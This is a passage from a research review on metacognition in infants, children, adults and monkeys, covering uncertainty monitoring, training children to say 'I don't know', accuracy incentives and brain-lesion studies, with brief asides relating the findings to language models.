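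Gliga and Southgate (2016), in *Metacognition*, raise a more general doubt, that infants may act as they do because they don't remember, not because they know they don't. They accept that a weak memory alone cannot explain the search times. They suggest instead that infants sometimes start searching impulsively and remember the right location a moment later. Such infants would abandon the wrong box without judging their own choice. Researchers could check this by finding out whether the memory returns before or after the choice. They do not think the brain signal settles the matter either, since scientists still disagree, even about adults, over whether it reflects awareness of errors.

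The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that infants and animals need only judge how risky each option is and take the safer one, which requires no concept of knowledge or uncertainty. Josef Perner, a developmental psychologist, likewise distinguishes being uncertain about the world from representing oneself as not knowing. By that standard, none of the infant experiments demonstrates explicit monitoring, though Goupil and colleagues believe asking a parent for help already communicates uncertainty explicitly.

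These objections concern what infants represent more than whether their behaviour tracks their own mistakes. After a 3-second delay, right and wrong trials looked the same to the infant, so a visible sign of difficulty cannot explain why search times differed. Something that varied with the infant's success must have affected the search, even if it was only a memory that came back late. Such a signal could support selective abstention, whether or not the infant understands what knowledge is. Brain-lesion studies in monkeys address the same dispute.

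### From looking back and forth to judging confidence

Leckey, Selmeczy and Ghetti (2025), in *Two-year-olds’ visual exploration of response options during memory decisions predicts metamemory monitoring*, tested over a year whether early behaviour of this kind predicts how well a child later judges her own answers, which would suggest that the behaviour is related to monitoring. They showed pictures to 176 children aged 25 to 34 months, then asked them to pick the old picture from pairs of one old and one new. An eye tracker counted how often each child looked from one picture to the other before choosing.

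About a year later, 157 of the children took a similar test and rated their confidence after each answer by choosing one of three pictures. The researchers scored monitoring as a child's average confidence in right answers minus her average confidence in wrong ones. Children who had looked back and forth more at age two scored higher at age three. After adjustment for age, memory accuracy and overall confidence, each additional standard deviation of looking back and forth was associated with a monitoring score a quarter of a standard deviation higher.

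How often the two-year-olds looked back and forth predicted their later monitoring only when they were making a decision, not when they merely watched the pairs. Parents' reports of how often the children said "I don't know" did not predict later monitoring, and neither did the children's understanding of other people's beliefs at three. *Toddlers' visual exploration during decisions predicts uncertainty monitoring 1 year later* (Leckey, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) reports the same link between looking and later monitoring with partly hidden pictures instead of remembered ones.

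This suggests that the early behaviour is relevant, but it does not show that two-year-olds monitor their memories. Leckey and her colleagues interpret the looking as a way of gathering evidence, which may give children more chances to notice that some decisions feel different from others. Control of attention probably plays a part, because toddlers must resist staring at the new picture. The researchers had expected slow answers at two to predict better monitoring, because they took slowness as a sign of hesitation, but in the memory study the faster children did better.

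As a group, the three-year-olds in the memory study showed no sign of monitoring their own knowledge. Their confidence on the three-point scale was only 0.02 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who looked back and forth more were more often right but less confident overall. They may have taken the extra checking as a reason for doubt.

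### Confidence judgements between three and five

Children can express ignorance well before they can rate their confidence. *Gestural and Prosodic Development Act as Sister Systems* describes a study that recorded 64 American children every four months. By 22 months, a fifth of them had turned up their palms to signal that they didn't know something, and between 22 and 26 months, children began to say things like "I don't know". However, children who use these words don't necessarily use them at the right times.

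In 2011, Lyons and Ghetti asked 74 children aged three, four and five to identify pictures and words, and to report after each answer whether they were certain. Even the three-year-olds were more often certain when they were right than when they were wrong, and the difference grew with age. The three-year-olds seemed to judge their certainty mainly by how long they had taken to answer, while the older children did not.

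Hesitation is an example of Hampton's second kind of cue, in which the subject responds to its own behaviour. It is a good cue if slow answers are more often wrong. It gives information about the child as well as the picture, because two children can look at the same drawing and only one may hesitate. A child who relies on hesitation can therefore monitor her answers without inspecting the memories behind them.

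Lyons and Ghetti then gave children of the same ages a chance to decline to answer. *'I don't want to pick!' Preschoolers know when they aren't sure*, from UC Davis, describes how the children picked out a particular object, such as a cup or a car, from ambiguous drawings and pointed to a confident or a doubtful face to show how sure they were. In one version they had to choose a drawing, and in another they could also say that they didn't want to pick. They mostly declined where they had felt unsure when they had to choose, and declining made their remaining answers more accurate.

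The comparison of the two versions shows that feelings of uncertainty and refusals are correlated in three-year-olds, but an especially unclear drawing could have caused both.

Children found it harder to judge their own memories. Hembacher and Ghetti (2014), in *Don't Look at My Answer*, tested 81 children aged three to five. *Preschoolers Can Reflect on What They Don't Know*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the procedure. The children saw drawings of things such as a piano or a balloon, half of them once and half twice. They then tried to pick the familiar drawing from each pair and rated their confidence. Finally, they sorted their answers into two boxes, one for answers the researchers would check for a prize and one for answers the researchers should not see.

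Four- and five-year-olds were less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, and less confident about drawings they had seen once than about those they had seen twice. They withheld their least confident answers, which made the answers they submitted more accurate. Three-year-olds did none of this reliably. Among their right answers, however, they too withheld the ones they were least sure of, so they were acting on their confidence before it could distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

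The Association for Psychological Science also reports that three-year-olds with good scores were more confident overall than those with poor scores. This comparison between children does not show that any of them could tell which of their own answers were wrong.

Three-year-olds could judge their answers about pictures and words but, in two separate studies, could not judge their memories of pictures they had seen earlier. Baer and Kidd's 2022 review, *Learning with certainty in childhood*, found that young children's skill at judging their own answers does not carry across all subjects. Children between four and seven who are good at judging how certain they are about which group has more dots are also good at judging how certain they are about which shape is larger, but not necessarily about which face is happier. Between six and nine, children who are good at one of these three tend to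 be good at the others. A three-year-old's success at judging one kind of answer is therefore poor evidence of how well they can judge another kind.

Baer and Kidd argue that children have a sense of certainty from early on, but that it is coarse, so small children can distinguish only extreme cases. With age, children learn to tell closer degrees of certainty apart and get better at deciding how much certainty is enough to answer without help. Some of the apparent improvement may come from better memory. Researchers can correct for this in adults, but the correction requires hundreds of trials, more than small children will sit through.

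### The partial ignorance task

In the memory tests, children judge an answer that they have already given. The partial ignorance task asks a simpler question, whether the child knows what is in a box, and much older children get it wrong. Rohwer, Kloo and Perner published the best-known version in 2012. Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children’s Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, used the same procedure, which has three conditions:

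- With full knowledge, the experimenter shows the child one toy and says that it will go into the box.
- With total ignorance, the experimenter shows no toy, and says only that a toy will go into the box.
- With partial ignorance, the experimenter shows two toys and says that one of them will go into the box, then hides one behind a screen.

Each time, the experimenter then asks whether the child knows what is inside. Three- and four-year-olds mostly answer correctly in the first two conditions. In the third, children younger than about six tend to say that they know. Many then name a toy, although they have only an even chance of being right.

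Kim and colleagues gave 18 three-year-olds and 18 four-year-olds two tests with the same three conditions. In the first, another adult, Max, wanted to know what was in the box, and the child could tell him or leave it to the experimenter. Children agreed to tell him on 63% of trials with full knowledge, 47% with partial ignorance and 33% with total ignorance. They also shrugged, tilted their heads or looked away more often than in the second test, the standard task, where the experimenter asked them directly whether they knew. In the standard task, they did much worse in the partial ignorance condition than they had in the first test, and about as well in the other two.

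The children's willingness to tell Max was thus a rough guide to how much they knew. They declined on more than a third of the trials on which they knew the answer, but shyness alone should not have made them decline more often when they had less information.

Rohwer, Kloo and Perner think that younger children falsely claim to know because they do not yet fully understand where knowledge comes from, and so do not realise that they needed to see the particular toy go in. Kim and colleagues prefer the idea that children have only partly learned the concept of knowing, so they can apply it when they have seen everything or nothing, but cannot connect it with the uncertainty they feel when they have seen only part of what happened.

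Another possibility is that children judge whether they know something by how easily an answer comes to mind. In the partial ignorance condition, they have just seen two toys, so a name comes to mind at once, and they may mistake that ease for knowledge. In the total ignorance condition, no particular toy comes to mind. This would explain why giving children more information makes their judgement worse. Adults' feelings of knowing can mislead them in a similar way when those feelings depend on partial information.

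The wording may matter too. A child can say she knows what is in the box without naming a toy, but Max needs the name of a particular one. Kim and colleagues tried to allow for this by asking follow-up questions and giving credit to children who named a toy but then admitted to guessing. They also suggest that children like to contribute and may claim more than they know when nobody will act on the answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and all the children did the test with Max first.

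### A partner who needs the answer

Meyer and colleagues suspected that the standard question is an odd one to ask a child, because the experimenter hid the toy and already knows the answer. Admitting ignorance only helps the child pass a test. Some theorists believe that people talk about their uncertainty mainly to cooperate. If so, children should do better when somebody really needs the information. The researchers tested this prediction in four studies with 195 German children.

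In Studies 1a, 1b and 2, an experimenter hid one of three toy animals in a three-sided box and left the room. A second adult had to name the animal to win a sticker, and asked the child for help. In the full-knowledge condition, the child sat at a clear window in the box. In the partial-ignorance condition, the child sat at a blurred window in Studies 1a and 1b, and at a solid side in Study 2. Study 3 had no second adult, and the experimenter who had hidden the animal asked the question herself. The table shows how often children admitted ignorance.

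| Study | Who asked | Age and number of children | With partial ignorance | With full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, any sign of uncertainty | Partner | 3 years (34) | 84% | 21% |
| 1a, any sign of uncertainty | Partner | 5 years (32) | 89% | 22% |
| 1b, explicit admission | Partner | 3 years (32) | 81% | 2% |
| 1b, explicit admission | Partner | 5 years (32) | 61% | 6% |
| 2, explicit admission | Partner | 3 years (32) | 63% | 3% |
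| 3, explicit admission | Experimenter | 3 years (33) | 45% | 5% |

Study 1a used an open question, "Can you tell me which animal it is?", and counted guesses in a questioning tone and attempts to peek into the box. The later studies used the question "Do you know which animal it is?" and counted only a clear denial, such as "No" or a shake of the head. The low figures in the last column matter as much as the high ones beside them, because a child who always said "I don't know" would score 100% in both columns.

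About 90% of the three-year-olds' correct admissions to the partner that they didn't know came in reply to the first question, compared with about 70% when the experimenter asked. Repeated questioning therefore couldn't have prompted most of these admissions. It might have prompted the others, since a child who names an animal and then hears "Do you know this?" could take it as a hint to change her answer.

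The evidence that the partner made the difference is much weaker. The fall from 81% in Study 1b to 45% in Study 3 combines two changes, because Study 3 also had no blurred window to remind children that they couldn't see. The fairest comparison is with Study 2, which used the same solid side. The figure was 63% in Study 2 and 45% in Study 3, and the researchers' test of whether the partner improved the children's judgements was not significant (p = 0.11). The two studies also tested different children.

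Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that Study 3 did not fully support their hypothesis. Three-year-olds did better in it than in earlier experiments without a partner, where they admitted partial ignorance on 22% of trials (Rohwer and colleagues) and 30% (Kim and colleagues), so something besides the partner must have helped. The researchers suggest that a box with one clear side made the contrast between knowing and not knowing more obvious, or that talking to the experimenter was already social enough. The five-year-olds admitted ignorance less often than the three-year-olds in Study 1b, which would not happen if the ability simply matured with age.

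Despite these doubts, the studies show that many three-year-olds can say they don't know in a situation where older children had seemed unable to. Before the first studies, a warm-up game encouraged the children by teaching them that it was acceptable to admit ignorance. How far instruction, feedback and rewards can improve such answers is a separate question.

Visible cues are a problem here too. A child at the clear window can see the animal and a child at the solid side cannot, so the rule "if I couldn't see it, I don't know" always gives the right answer. Following this rule is an achievement and involves thinking about one's own access to information, but it doesn't require judging one's memory. In Hembacher and Ghetti's test, the children had looked at every drawing they were supposed to remember, so they had to rely on memory alone to judge which ones they had retained. For a language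 model, questions about events after its training data ended differ in a similar way from questions about obscure facts that the data may have contained.

### Predicting future recall

Young children are most overconfident when they predict how much they will remember. Meyer and colleagues cite work by Lipko, Dunlosky and Merriman and by Finn and Metcalfe in which children expected to recall more than they did. In Lipko and her colleagues' experiments, preschoolers remained overconfident even after practice with the task. Older children do better at related predictions. Beran and colleagues mention a study in which third-graders were better than first-graders at predicting which names of pictures they would recognise.

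A child who has just picked a drawing can notice that she hesitated when she judges her answer. Predicting recall is harder, because a child who is still studying has not yet tried to recall anything and has to allow for future forgetting. Nelson and Leonesio's adult students made the same kind of mistake when they stopped studying too soon.

Children also misjudge what they have understood and when they learned it. Some claim to have understood instructions that were incomplete or made no sense. Others say they have always known a word they have only just learned. This second mistake may prolong overconfidence, because children who forget that they once did not know something lose some of the evidence that their knowledge has gaps.

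## Experiments in teaching children to say they do not know

Children sometimes answer a question even when they can tell it makes no sense. In *The use of ground rules in investigative interviews with children*, Brubacher, Poole and Dickinson (2015) describe an experiment in which Waterman, Blades and Spencer asked children as young as five questions such as "Is a box louder than a knee?" The children answered most of the yes-or-no questions, but in a later session they called 92% of them silly. They said "I don't know" more readily to questions such as "Where do circles live?", which don't offer answers to choose from.

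These children recognised the problem and answered anyway, perhaps because the adults who question them usually know the answer and expect an attempt. Telling children they may decline to answer could correct this failure of control. It would not help them tell which of their answers are wrong, so researchers also need to check whether the children decline more of the questions they can answer.

### Paying children for accuracy

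Koriat, Goldsmith and colleagues (2001), in *The Credibility of Children's Testimony*, showed 160 Israeli schoolchildren a five-minute slide show about a family coaxing their cat down from an electricity pole. Half the children were about 7 to 9 years old and half about 10 to 12. Each child then received 30 questions about the story, either with five options or with a blank line for the answer.

Some children had to answer every question, even if they were guessing. The others played a game in which they could skip questions, gained one point for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer. Their prize depended on their total. In a second experiment, another 80 children played a harsher game in which a single wrong answer lost them all their points. A year after the first experiment, 51 of the children who had played the original game took the test again under all three sets of rules,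 without seeing the slides again.

| Time of test and rules | Questions answered | Accuracy of answers given | Right answers, as a share of all questions | Points per question at +1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same day, no skipping | 100% | 68% | 68% | 0.37 |
| Same day, one point lost per error | 78% | 81% | 63% | 0.48 |
| Same day, all points lost after one error | 67% | 88% | 58% | 0.50 |
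| One year later, no skipping | 100% | 38% | 38% | −0.24 |
| One year later, one point lost per error | 58% | 50% | 28% | −0.02 |
| One year later, all points lost after one error | 27% | 65% | 17% | 0.07 |

The last column shows results calculated from the group averages, using the milder game's scoring for every row. A child who skipped everything would score 0.

In the first experiment, the chance to skip raised the accuracy of the answers children gave by 13 percentage points but lowered the share of all questions they answered correctly by 5 points. Extra effort can't easily explain the gain in accuracy, because children who searched their memories harder should have found more right answers. Koriat and colleagues later asked the children to answer the questions they had skipped. Excluding four children who had skipped nothing, 24% of these answers were right, compared with 82% of the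 answers the children had chosen to give. With equal rewards and penalties, Chow's threshold is 50%, so on average the children were right to skip those questions.

The harsher game has a much higher threshold for answering. If a child has already given 19 answers, adding another with probability p of being right raises the expected score only if 20p is greater than 19, so p must be above 95%. The children became more cautious, but they still gave 20 answers on average, and only 20 of the 80 made no mistakes and kept their points.

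After a year, the children could still improve their accuracy by skipping questions, but under the milder rules they did no better than if they had skipped every one. The younger children remembered less than the older ones but skipped slightly fewer questions, and 44% of their answers were right, compared with 56% for the older group. Part of this difference was probably because the older children were more cautious, since 27.5% of the answers they held back were right, compared with 17.4% for the younger children.

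The experiments show that children from about seven can selectively decline to answer and can adjust to a penalty. They don't show that payment makes children better at judging what they know, because the researchers collected no confidence ratings and a child could produce the change between the two games just by requiring more confidence before answering.

The milder game also combined permission to skip with a reward for accuracy. Claudia Roebers and her colleagues examined both in children aged six to eight and in adults, who answered questions about a video they had seen three weeks earlier. Brubacher and colleagues report that answer quality was lowest when people had to answer everything, higher when they could decline, and highest when they also received rewards and penalties. But the people who received these incentives were also told after each question whether they had been right.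 A later experiment varied incentives and feedback separately, and combining them worked best at every age.

### Practising "I don't know" before an interview

Police officers and social workers who interview children often begin by explaining that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. Researchers test such instructions by staging an event for children, giving the instructions to only some of them, and then questioning them all. Some questions are misleading because they assume something that did not happen, and others ask for information the children never had.

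Mulder and Vrij (1996), in *Explaining conversation rules to children*, tested two simple instructions with 114 children in Amsterdam: that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer, and that the interviewer could not help. Gee, Gregory and Pipe (1999), in *‘What colour is your pet dinosaur?’*, gave older children practice before asking about their visit to a science centre. Saywitz and Moan-Hardie taught seven-year-olds to resist misleading questions about a classroom activity from two weeks earlier, partly by having them tell themselves not to go along with the interviewer. Waterman and Blades (2011), in *Helping children correctly say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions*, also asked about a classroom event. According to Brubacher and colleagues, all the children in that experiment had permission to say "I don't know", but only some were also reminded that the interviewer had not been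 there.

| Study | Ages | Preparation | Misleading or unanswerable questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulder and Vrij | 4–10 | One or both instructions | Fewer wrong answers | No effect |
| Saywitz and Moan-Hardie, first study | 7 | Explanation, practice and feedback | Fewer wrong answers | Fewer right answers, more "I don't know" |
| Gee and colleagues, first study | 9–13 | Practice in declining | Fewer wrong answers | Fewer right answers |
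| Gee and colleagues, second study | 9–11 | Practice in declining and in answering | Fewer wrong answers | No effect |
| Waterman and Blades, first study | 6 and 8 | Reminder that the interviewer was absent | More "I don't know" at age 6 | No fewer right answers |

The most useful result for designing such training comes from comparing Gee and colleagues' two studies. In the first, children practised on questions they could not answer, such as "Is my middle name Barbara or Jane?", and were praised for saying "I don't know", so a child could do perfectly by saying it every time. In the second, the researchers added ordinary questions to the practice and praised right answers to them. Both kinds of practice reduced errors on misleading questions, but only the first also reduced right answers to other questions. Saywitz and Moan-Hardie made a similar change after their first study, encouraging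 children to answer whenever they understood the question and remembered the information.

Better recall may also help. In their second study, Waterman and Blades let some children describe the event in their own words before questioning them. These children said "I don't know" more often to unanswerable yes-or-no questions. The six-year-olds among them also answered more of the answerable questions correctly, which a general reluctance to answer can't explain.

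Even the best of these results are weaker evidence of monitoring than the skipped answers in Koriat and colleagues' experiments, because a child can reject a question about a pet dinosaur that doesn't exist by recognising the kind of question, without judging her own memory.

Brief instructions often have little effect on the youngest children. Brubacher and colleagues reviewed 15 experiments on the rule that children should say "I don't know" when they do not know an answer. In two of them, researchers only stated the rule to children no older than five and found no benefit. In another, by Moston, children aged six to ten declined to answer more often after hearing a simple statement of the rule, but were no more accurate. Fuller explanations worked better. Nesbitt and Markham showed three- to five-year-olds a fox puppet for 20 minutes in situations where it should say "I don't know". The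 children later declined to answer more often and gave a higher proportion of correct responses overall.

It's hard to tell how much practice adds to a good explanation. In most experiments with practice, the interview took place at least a week after a live event. Most experiments without practice tested children on the same day, and only about half used a live event. Differences in what the children remembered could therefore look like effects of practice.

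Learning the rule not to guess doesn't guarantee that a child will use it at the right time. *Children's Performance On Ground Rules Questions* (Dickinson, Brubacher and Poole, 2015) reports that this instruction was among the easiest for children to understand. But *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules* (Brown, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) reports that success in practice did not predict whether children used a rule when they talked about a real event. The 99 children in that study were aged 4 to 12, and 44 had intellectual disabilities. Few used the rules often, and children's level of development predicted the accuracy of their accounts better than their use of the rules did. Children who used the rules resisted suggestive questions better, even after the researchers accounted for development.

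Brown and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Danby and others, in which practice led children aged five to nine to say "I don't know" more often but did not make them more accurate. McWilliams, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Don't know responding in young maltreated children*, studied maltreated children aged four to seven. Palo Alto University's *Color coding, numbering, and “Wh”- questions in child interviews* reports that in that study, instructions to say "I don't know" reduced accurate answers as well as inaccurate ones.

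In real investigations, an adult's reaction may matter more than the opening instruction. *An Examination of “Don't Know” Responses in Forensic Interviews with Children* (Earhart, La Rooy and colleagues, 2014) analysed 76 interviews about alleged sexual abuse in England and Wales, with children aged 4 to 13. Interviewers had told half of the children that they could say "I don't know", and the researchers matched them with similar children who had not been told. The two groups said it about equally often. None of the children had practised saying it, and interviewers rejected nearly 30% of their "I don't know" answers. They usually went on to ask riskier questions about the same topic, which the children often answered despite having just said they didn't know. The interviewers were in effect rewarding guesses, as most benchmarks do for language models. The researchers could not check how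 many of these answers were wrong, because nobody knew exactly what had happened to the children.

### Feedback, extra time and surprises

Other researchers have tried to improve children's confidence judgements directly, though a fall in overconfidence need not mean better discrimination.

Feedback can make young children less overconfident. Urban and Urban (2021), in *Anchoring Effect of Performance Feedback on Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring*, gave 40 five- and six-year-olds twelve puzzles about number patterns. After each puzzle, the children rated how sure they were of their answer and then how sure they were of solving the next puzzle. Between the two ratings, half of them heard whether they had been right. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means complete confidence with no right answers, the feedback reduced overconfidence about the next puzzle from 0.63 to 0.40.

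The children solved only about a third of the puzzles, so most of the feedback was negative. A child who became less sure of everything would have had a lower bias score without getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers examined confidence after wrong answers, but did not compare it with confidence after right ones. Children who had just heard that one answer was wrong were less sure of their next wrong answer, even before getting feedback on it. Urban and Urban conclude that the children relied on the feedback more than on their own experience of the puzzle. A second experiment with 59 children and patterns of objects gave similar results.

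If that conclusion is right, feedback taught the children that they were often wrong, but not which answers were wrong. However, the claim that feedback outweighed experience depends partly on comparing two estimated effects, 0.88 just after negative feedback and 0.66 after wrong answers in general. Each has a standard error of at least 0.35, so chance could easily explain the difference.

Extra time slightly improved children's ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In *Stop and think*, Wacker and Roebers (2022) taught pairs of pictures to 393 children in kindergarten and second grade. The children later saw one picture from each pair, chose its partner from four options and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. Half of them had to wait eight seconds between choosing and rating. On average, these children were 1.2 points more confident in their right answers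 than in their wrong ones, compared with 0.6 points for the children who did not wait. They were also less overconfident.

The pause came after the choice, so it could not have helped the children find the right picture. Its benefit was small, accounting for only about 1% of the variation in discrimination. During the pause, the children also watched an animation in which a character appeared to think about how sure to be. This may have prompted them to do the same, so the extra time alone may not explain the improvement. Wacker and Roebers had expected the pause to help kindergartners most, because younger children find it harder to hold back a first reaction, but it helped both age groups about equally.

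Surprising evidence may also sharpen children's judgements. Lapidow, Killeen and Walker (2022), in *Learning to recognize uncertainty vs. recognizing uncertainty to learn*, showed 43 four- and five-year-olds three paper windows with a shape behind each. One window was clear, one had a bar across it and one was completely covered. The experimenter held up a picture, such as a heart, explained that only some of the windows had that shape behind them, and asked how sure the children were about each window. She then revealed the shapes. In one of the first two rounds, the bar had hidden a gap in what looked like a whole heart.

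In the first round, 65% of the children were very sure about the clear window and 60% were very sure about the covered one. By the third round, 86% were very sure about the clear window and 33% about the covered one. Confidence rose where the children could see the shape and fell where they could not, so they had not just become more cautious. For the window with the bar, the share who were very sure fell from 60% to 44%, a change that could be due to chance.

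The experiment suggests that examples of being wrong can teach children to recognise uncertainty, but it doesn't establish that the surprise caused the improvement, because no comparison group saw the shapes without the surprise. The children may have improved because they had used the scale before, or because they had seen what was behind the covered window. They were also judging how much they could see, which is easier than judging a memory.

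### Whether overconfidence helps children learn

The developmental psychologist David Bjorklund and his colleagues have argued since the early 1990s that young children benefit from overestimating themselves. A four-year-old who knew how badly she would do at most new things might not try them. If she expects to succeed, she attempts harder tasks, keeps going after failures and gets more practice. On this view, teaching a child to judge herself accurately could do harm while she still has nearly everything to learn.

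In some experiments, preschoolers predicted how well they would copy an action such as juggling, and they expected to do much better than they did. Higher verbal intelligence went with greater overestimation among three- and four-year-olds but with greater accuracy among five-year-olds. In later work on memory, Shin, Bjorklund and Beck asked schoolchildren to predict how many items they would recall in each of several rounds. The children who overestimated most in the early rounds tended to improve more afterwards.

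This second finding has a statistical weakness. Suppose two children each predict that they will recall ten items, but one recalls four and the other eight. The first has overestimated by more, but she also has more room to improve. If her low score was partly bad luck, she will probably do better next time whatever she believes about herself. A link between overestimation and improvement could therefore appear even if confidence had no effect on effort.

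The link with intelligence doesn't show that optimism causes learning either. A better test would lower some children's expectations at random and measure whether they gave up sooner. Urban and Urban lowered expectations at random, and the children who received feedback solved 35% of the puzzles, compared with 31% for the others. There was no sign of harm, but all the children had to attempt the same twelve puzzles, so none could give up.

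Overconfidence may also have a simpler cause. Experiments by Finn and Metcalfe with children aged eight to ten, cited by Urban and Urban, suggest that children stay overconfident because they don't accurately remember how well they did before. Their optimism could still be useful, but that would not explain why they have it.

Even if right, Bjorklund's argument applies mainly to predictions about skills that improve with practice. A child can expect to learn to juggle and still recognise that she has just dropped a ball. She can also decline to name a toy she hasn't seen and still want to find out what it is. In Lapidow and colleagues' second experiment, children of the same age chose which window to explore. They preferred the ones that hid more, without having seen any surprises first, so at least in this task they were drawn to what they didn't know.

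## Memory and brain-injury studies that separate recall from monitoring

Adults who can't recall a name often feel sure that they would recognise it. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested whether this feeling is accurate. When people failed to answer a general-knowledge question, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system, they predicted whether they would recognise the answer, and later chose from options such as Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. Their predictions were fairly accurate in two experiments, with 22 and 16 people.

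Hart proposed that an internal monitor detects whether an answer is in memory even when the person can't retrieve it. Such a monitor would save people from searching for things they never learned. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares it to the directory of a computer disk, where a user can check whether a file exists without opening it.

Experiments with healthy adults suggest that people infer what they know from clues that can mislead them, rather than consulting a mental directory of what they know. Brain injuries do seem to support the idea of a directory, because they can damage monitoring while leaving memory largely unchanged.

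### Scoring a feeling of knowing

Researchers often score these predictions with a statistic called gamma. They take every pair of unrecalled questions in which the person later recognised one answer but not the other. They count the pairs in which the recognised answer had the higher rating, subtract the pairs in which it had the lower rating, and divide by the sum of the two counts. Gamma is 1 if the ratings always predict recognition correctly, 0 if they do no better than chance, and negative if they do worse than chance.

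Suppose someone predicts that they will recognise the answers to five questions and later recognises three, and predicts that they will fail on another five but recognises two. Matching each recognised answer with each unrecognised one gives 25 pairs. The predictions rank 3 × 3 = 9 pairs correctly and 2 × 2 = 4 incorrectly, so gamma is (9 − 4)/13, or about 0.38. Gamma leaves out the other 12 pairs, in which both questions got the same prediction. The AUROC counts each of those as half right, which gives (9 + 6)/25 = 0.6.

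Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, found an average gamma of 0.29 among 32 students. They describe the standard finding in this research as accuracy reliably above chance but far from perfect.

Some of the error comes from the multiple-choice test, because a student can pick the right answer by luck or by ruling out the others. Nelson and his colleagues therefore tried a second test without wrong options. They flashed the right answer on a screen for about 27 milliseconds, then made each flash longer than the last until the student could identify the word. Students tended to need fewer flashes for answers they had felt they would recognise, though the link was weak (a gamma of −0.16 between the feeling and the number of flashes).

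### Patients with equal memory but poorer monitoring

The most informative comparisons are between patients whose memory is equally good. In 1986, Shimamura and Squire compared patients who had Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe amnesia caused by chronic alcohol abuse and poor nutrition, with patients who had other kinds of amnesia. Fleming and Dolan report that the two groups did equally well on recognition, but the Korsakoff's patients' feelings of knowing were less accurate.

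Amnesia alone can't explain this difference, since both groups had it. Korsakoff's syndrome also shrinks the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eyes, so frontal damage became the leading explanation. Janowsky, Shimamura and Squire tested this in 1989 with patients who had frontal damage but no amnesia, and found that they also judged their memory poorly.

The opposite pattern also occurs. *Memory monitoring and memory control in chronic stroke patients* (Zortea, de Jou and de Salles, 2019) cites a study by Moulin and colleagues in which people with mild cognitive impairment remembered less than healthy volunteers but could still tell which items they were likely to remember.

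Later studies of frontal damage suggest that monitoring is more than one ability. In 2004, Schnyer and colleagues linked damage in the lower middle part of the right frontal lobe to less accurate feelings of knowing. The same patients' confidence judgements were normal when made after answering. Their memory was worse than normal, but not by enough to explain the whole deficit. Fleming and Dolan describe another group, with damage to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (also near the midline of the brain), who showed the same pattern although their recognition matched that of the comparison group. Pannu and colleagues found the reverse: poor confidence judgements occurred mainly in patients with damage to the outer side of the frontal lobes.

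People may therefore use different brain regions to predict whether they will recognise an answer than to judge an answer they have already given. If so, a test of one ability does not reliably measure the other.

Monitoring can also fail for one kind of task and not another. In 2014, Fleming and colleagues tested seven patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the very front of the brain. The patients were as accurate on a visual task and a memory task as 11 patients with temporal lobe damage and 19 healthy people. Compared with those two groups, their confidence was a poorer guide to their accuracy in the visual task, but just as good a guide in the memory task. Baer and Kidd found that young children's monitoring was also better in some tasks than in others.

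The skill does seem to carry over between similar tasks. Fleming and Dolan describe an experiment with two visual tasks in which people's performance on one was almost unrelated to their performance on the other (a correlation of 0.05), but how well their confidence tracked their accuracy was strongly related across the two (0.71). Memory researchers have found little evidence that individuals differ consistently in this skill, possibly because their tests contained too few questions.

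All of these conclusions come from small groups of people whose injuries differ. A stroke or an accident seldom damages only one region, and the early studies gave little evidence about which part of the frontal lobes mattered. Imperio and Chua (2024), in *Lack of effects of online HD-tDCS over the left or right DLPFC*, point out that many patients with inaccurate feelings of knowing also had poorer memory, which may have affected their judgements.

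### Lesions in monkeys

Surgeons can make the damage much more uniform in animals. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, tested three macaques that had lost the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex, three that had lost part of the orbitofrontal cortex, and seven with no lesion.

Each monkey touched a red cross on a screen and then a blue square. After a delay, two red crosses appeared, and the monkey earned a food pellet by touching the one in the original position. In one version of the task, the delay varied from 1 to 16 seconds. In the other, the delay was always 1 second but the distance between the crosses varied from 5 to 23 centimetres. The choice was harder when the crosses were closer together.

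The monkeys had no way to report confidence, so the researchers counted the faster half of each monkey's choices as confident and the slower half as unsure. Monkeys without lesions were right more often when they chose quickly. In the version with varying distances, monkeys with upper prefrontal lesions remembered positions normally, but their fast choices were not significantly more accurate than their slow ones. The orbitofrontal lesions did not have this effect.

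The operation spared the monkeys' memory but not the link between their speed and accuracy, so something besides weak memory must contribute to that link. This bears on the dispute about whether an animal or infant that hesitates is merely showing the effects of a weak memory.

The monkeys still may not have known that they were unsure. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, take lesion results like these as support for procedural monitoring, which doesn't require such awareness.

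One reason for caution is that the deficit appeared in only one version of the task, and the difference between the versions was not significant (p = 0.08). Kwok and colleagues also compared each monkey's score with scores from shuffled versions of its own data. On their main measure, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, one of the three monkeys with upper prefrontal lesions differed from chance about as clearly as three of the six intact monkeys that did this version. Speed is also only a rough measure of confidence, since the operation could have changed how quickly a monkey responded without changing how sure it was.

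Two earlier studies measured this more directly by having monkeys bet on their answers while researchers temporarily inactivated parts of the prefrontal cortex. Kwok and colleagues report that one region was necessary for judging memories of objects the monkeys had seen. A different region, at the very front, was involved in recognising that they had not seen an object before. Recognising that one doesn't know something may therefore require more than a weak version of the signal for knowing.

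### Strokes that affect monitoring or control

In their stroke study, Zortea and colleagues tested whether people's judgements of their own memory are accurate and whether people act on them. Twenty patients and 20 healthy people studied 20 pairs of words, rated how likely they were to remember each pair, and took a memory test. They then studied half of the pairs again for as long as they liked. Healthy people tended to spend more time on the pairs they had said they were less likely to remember.

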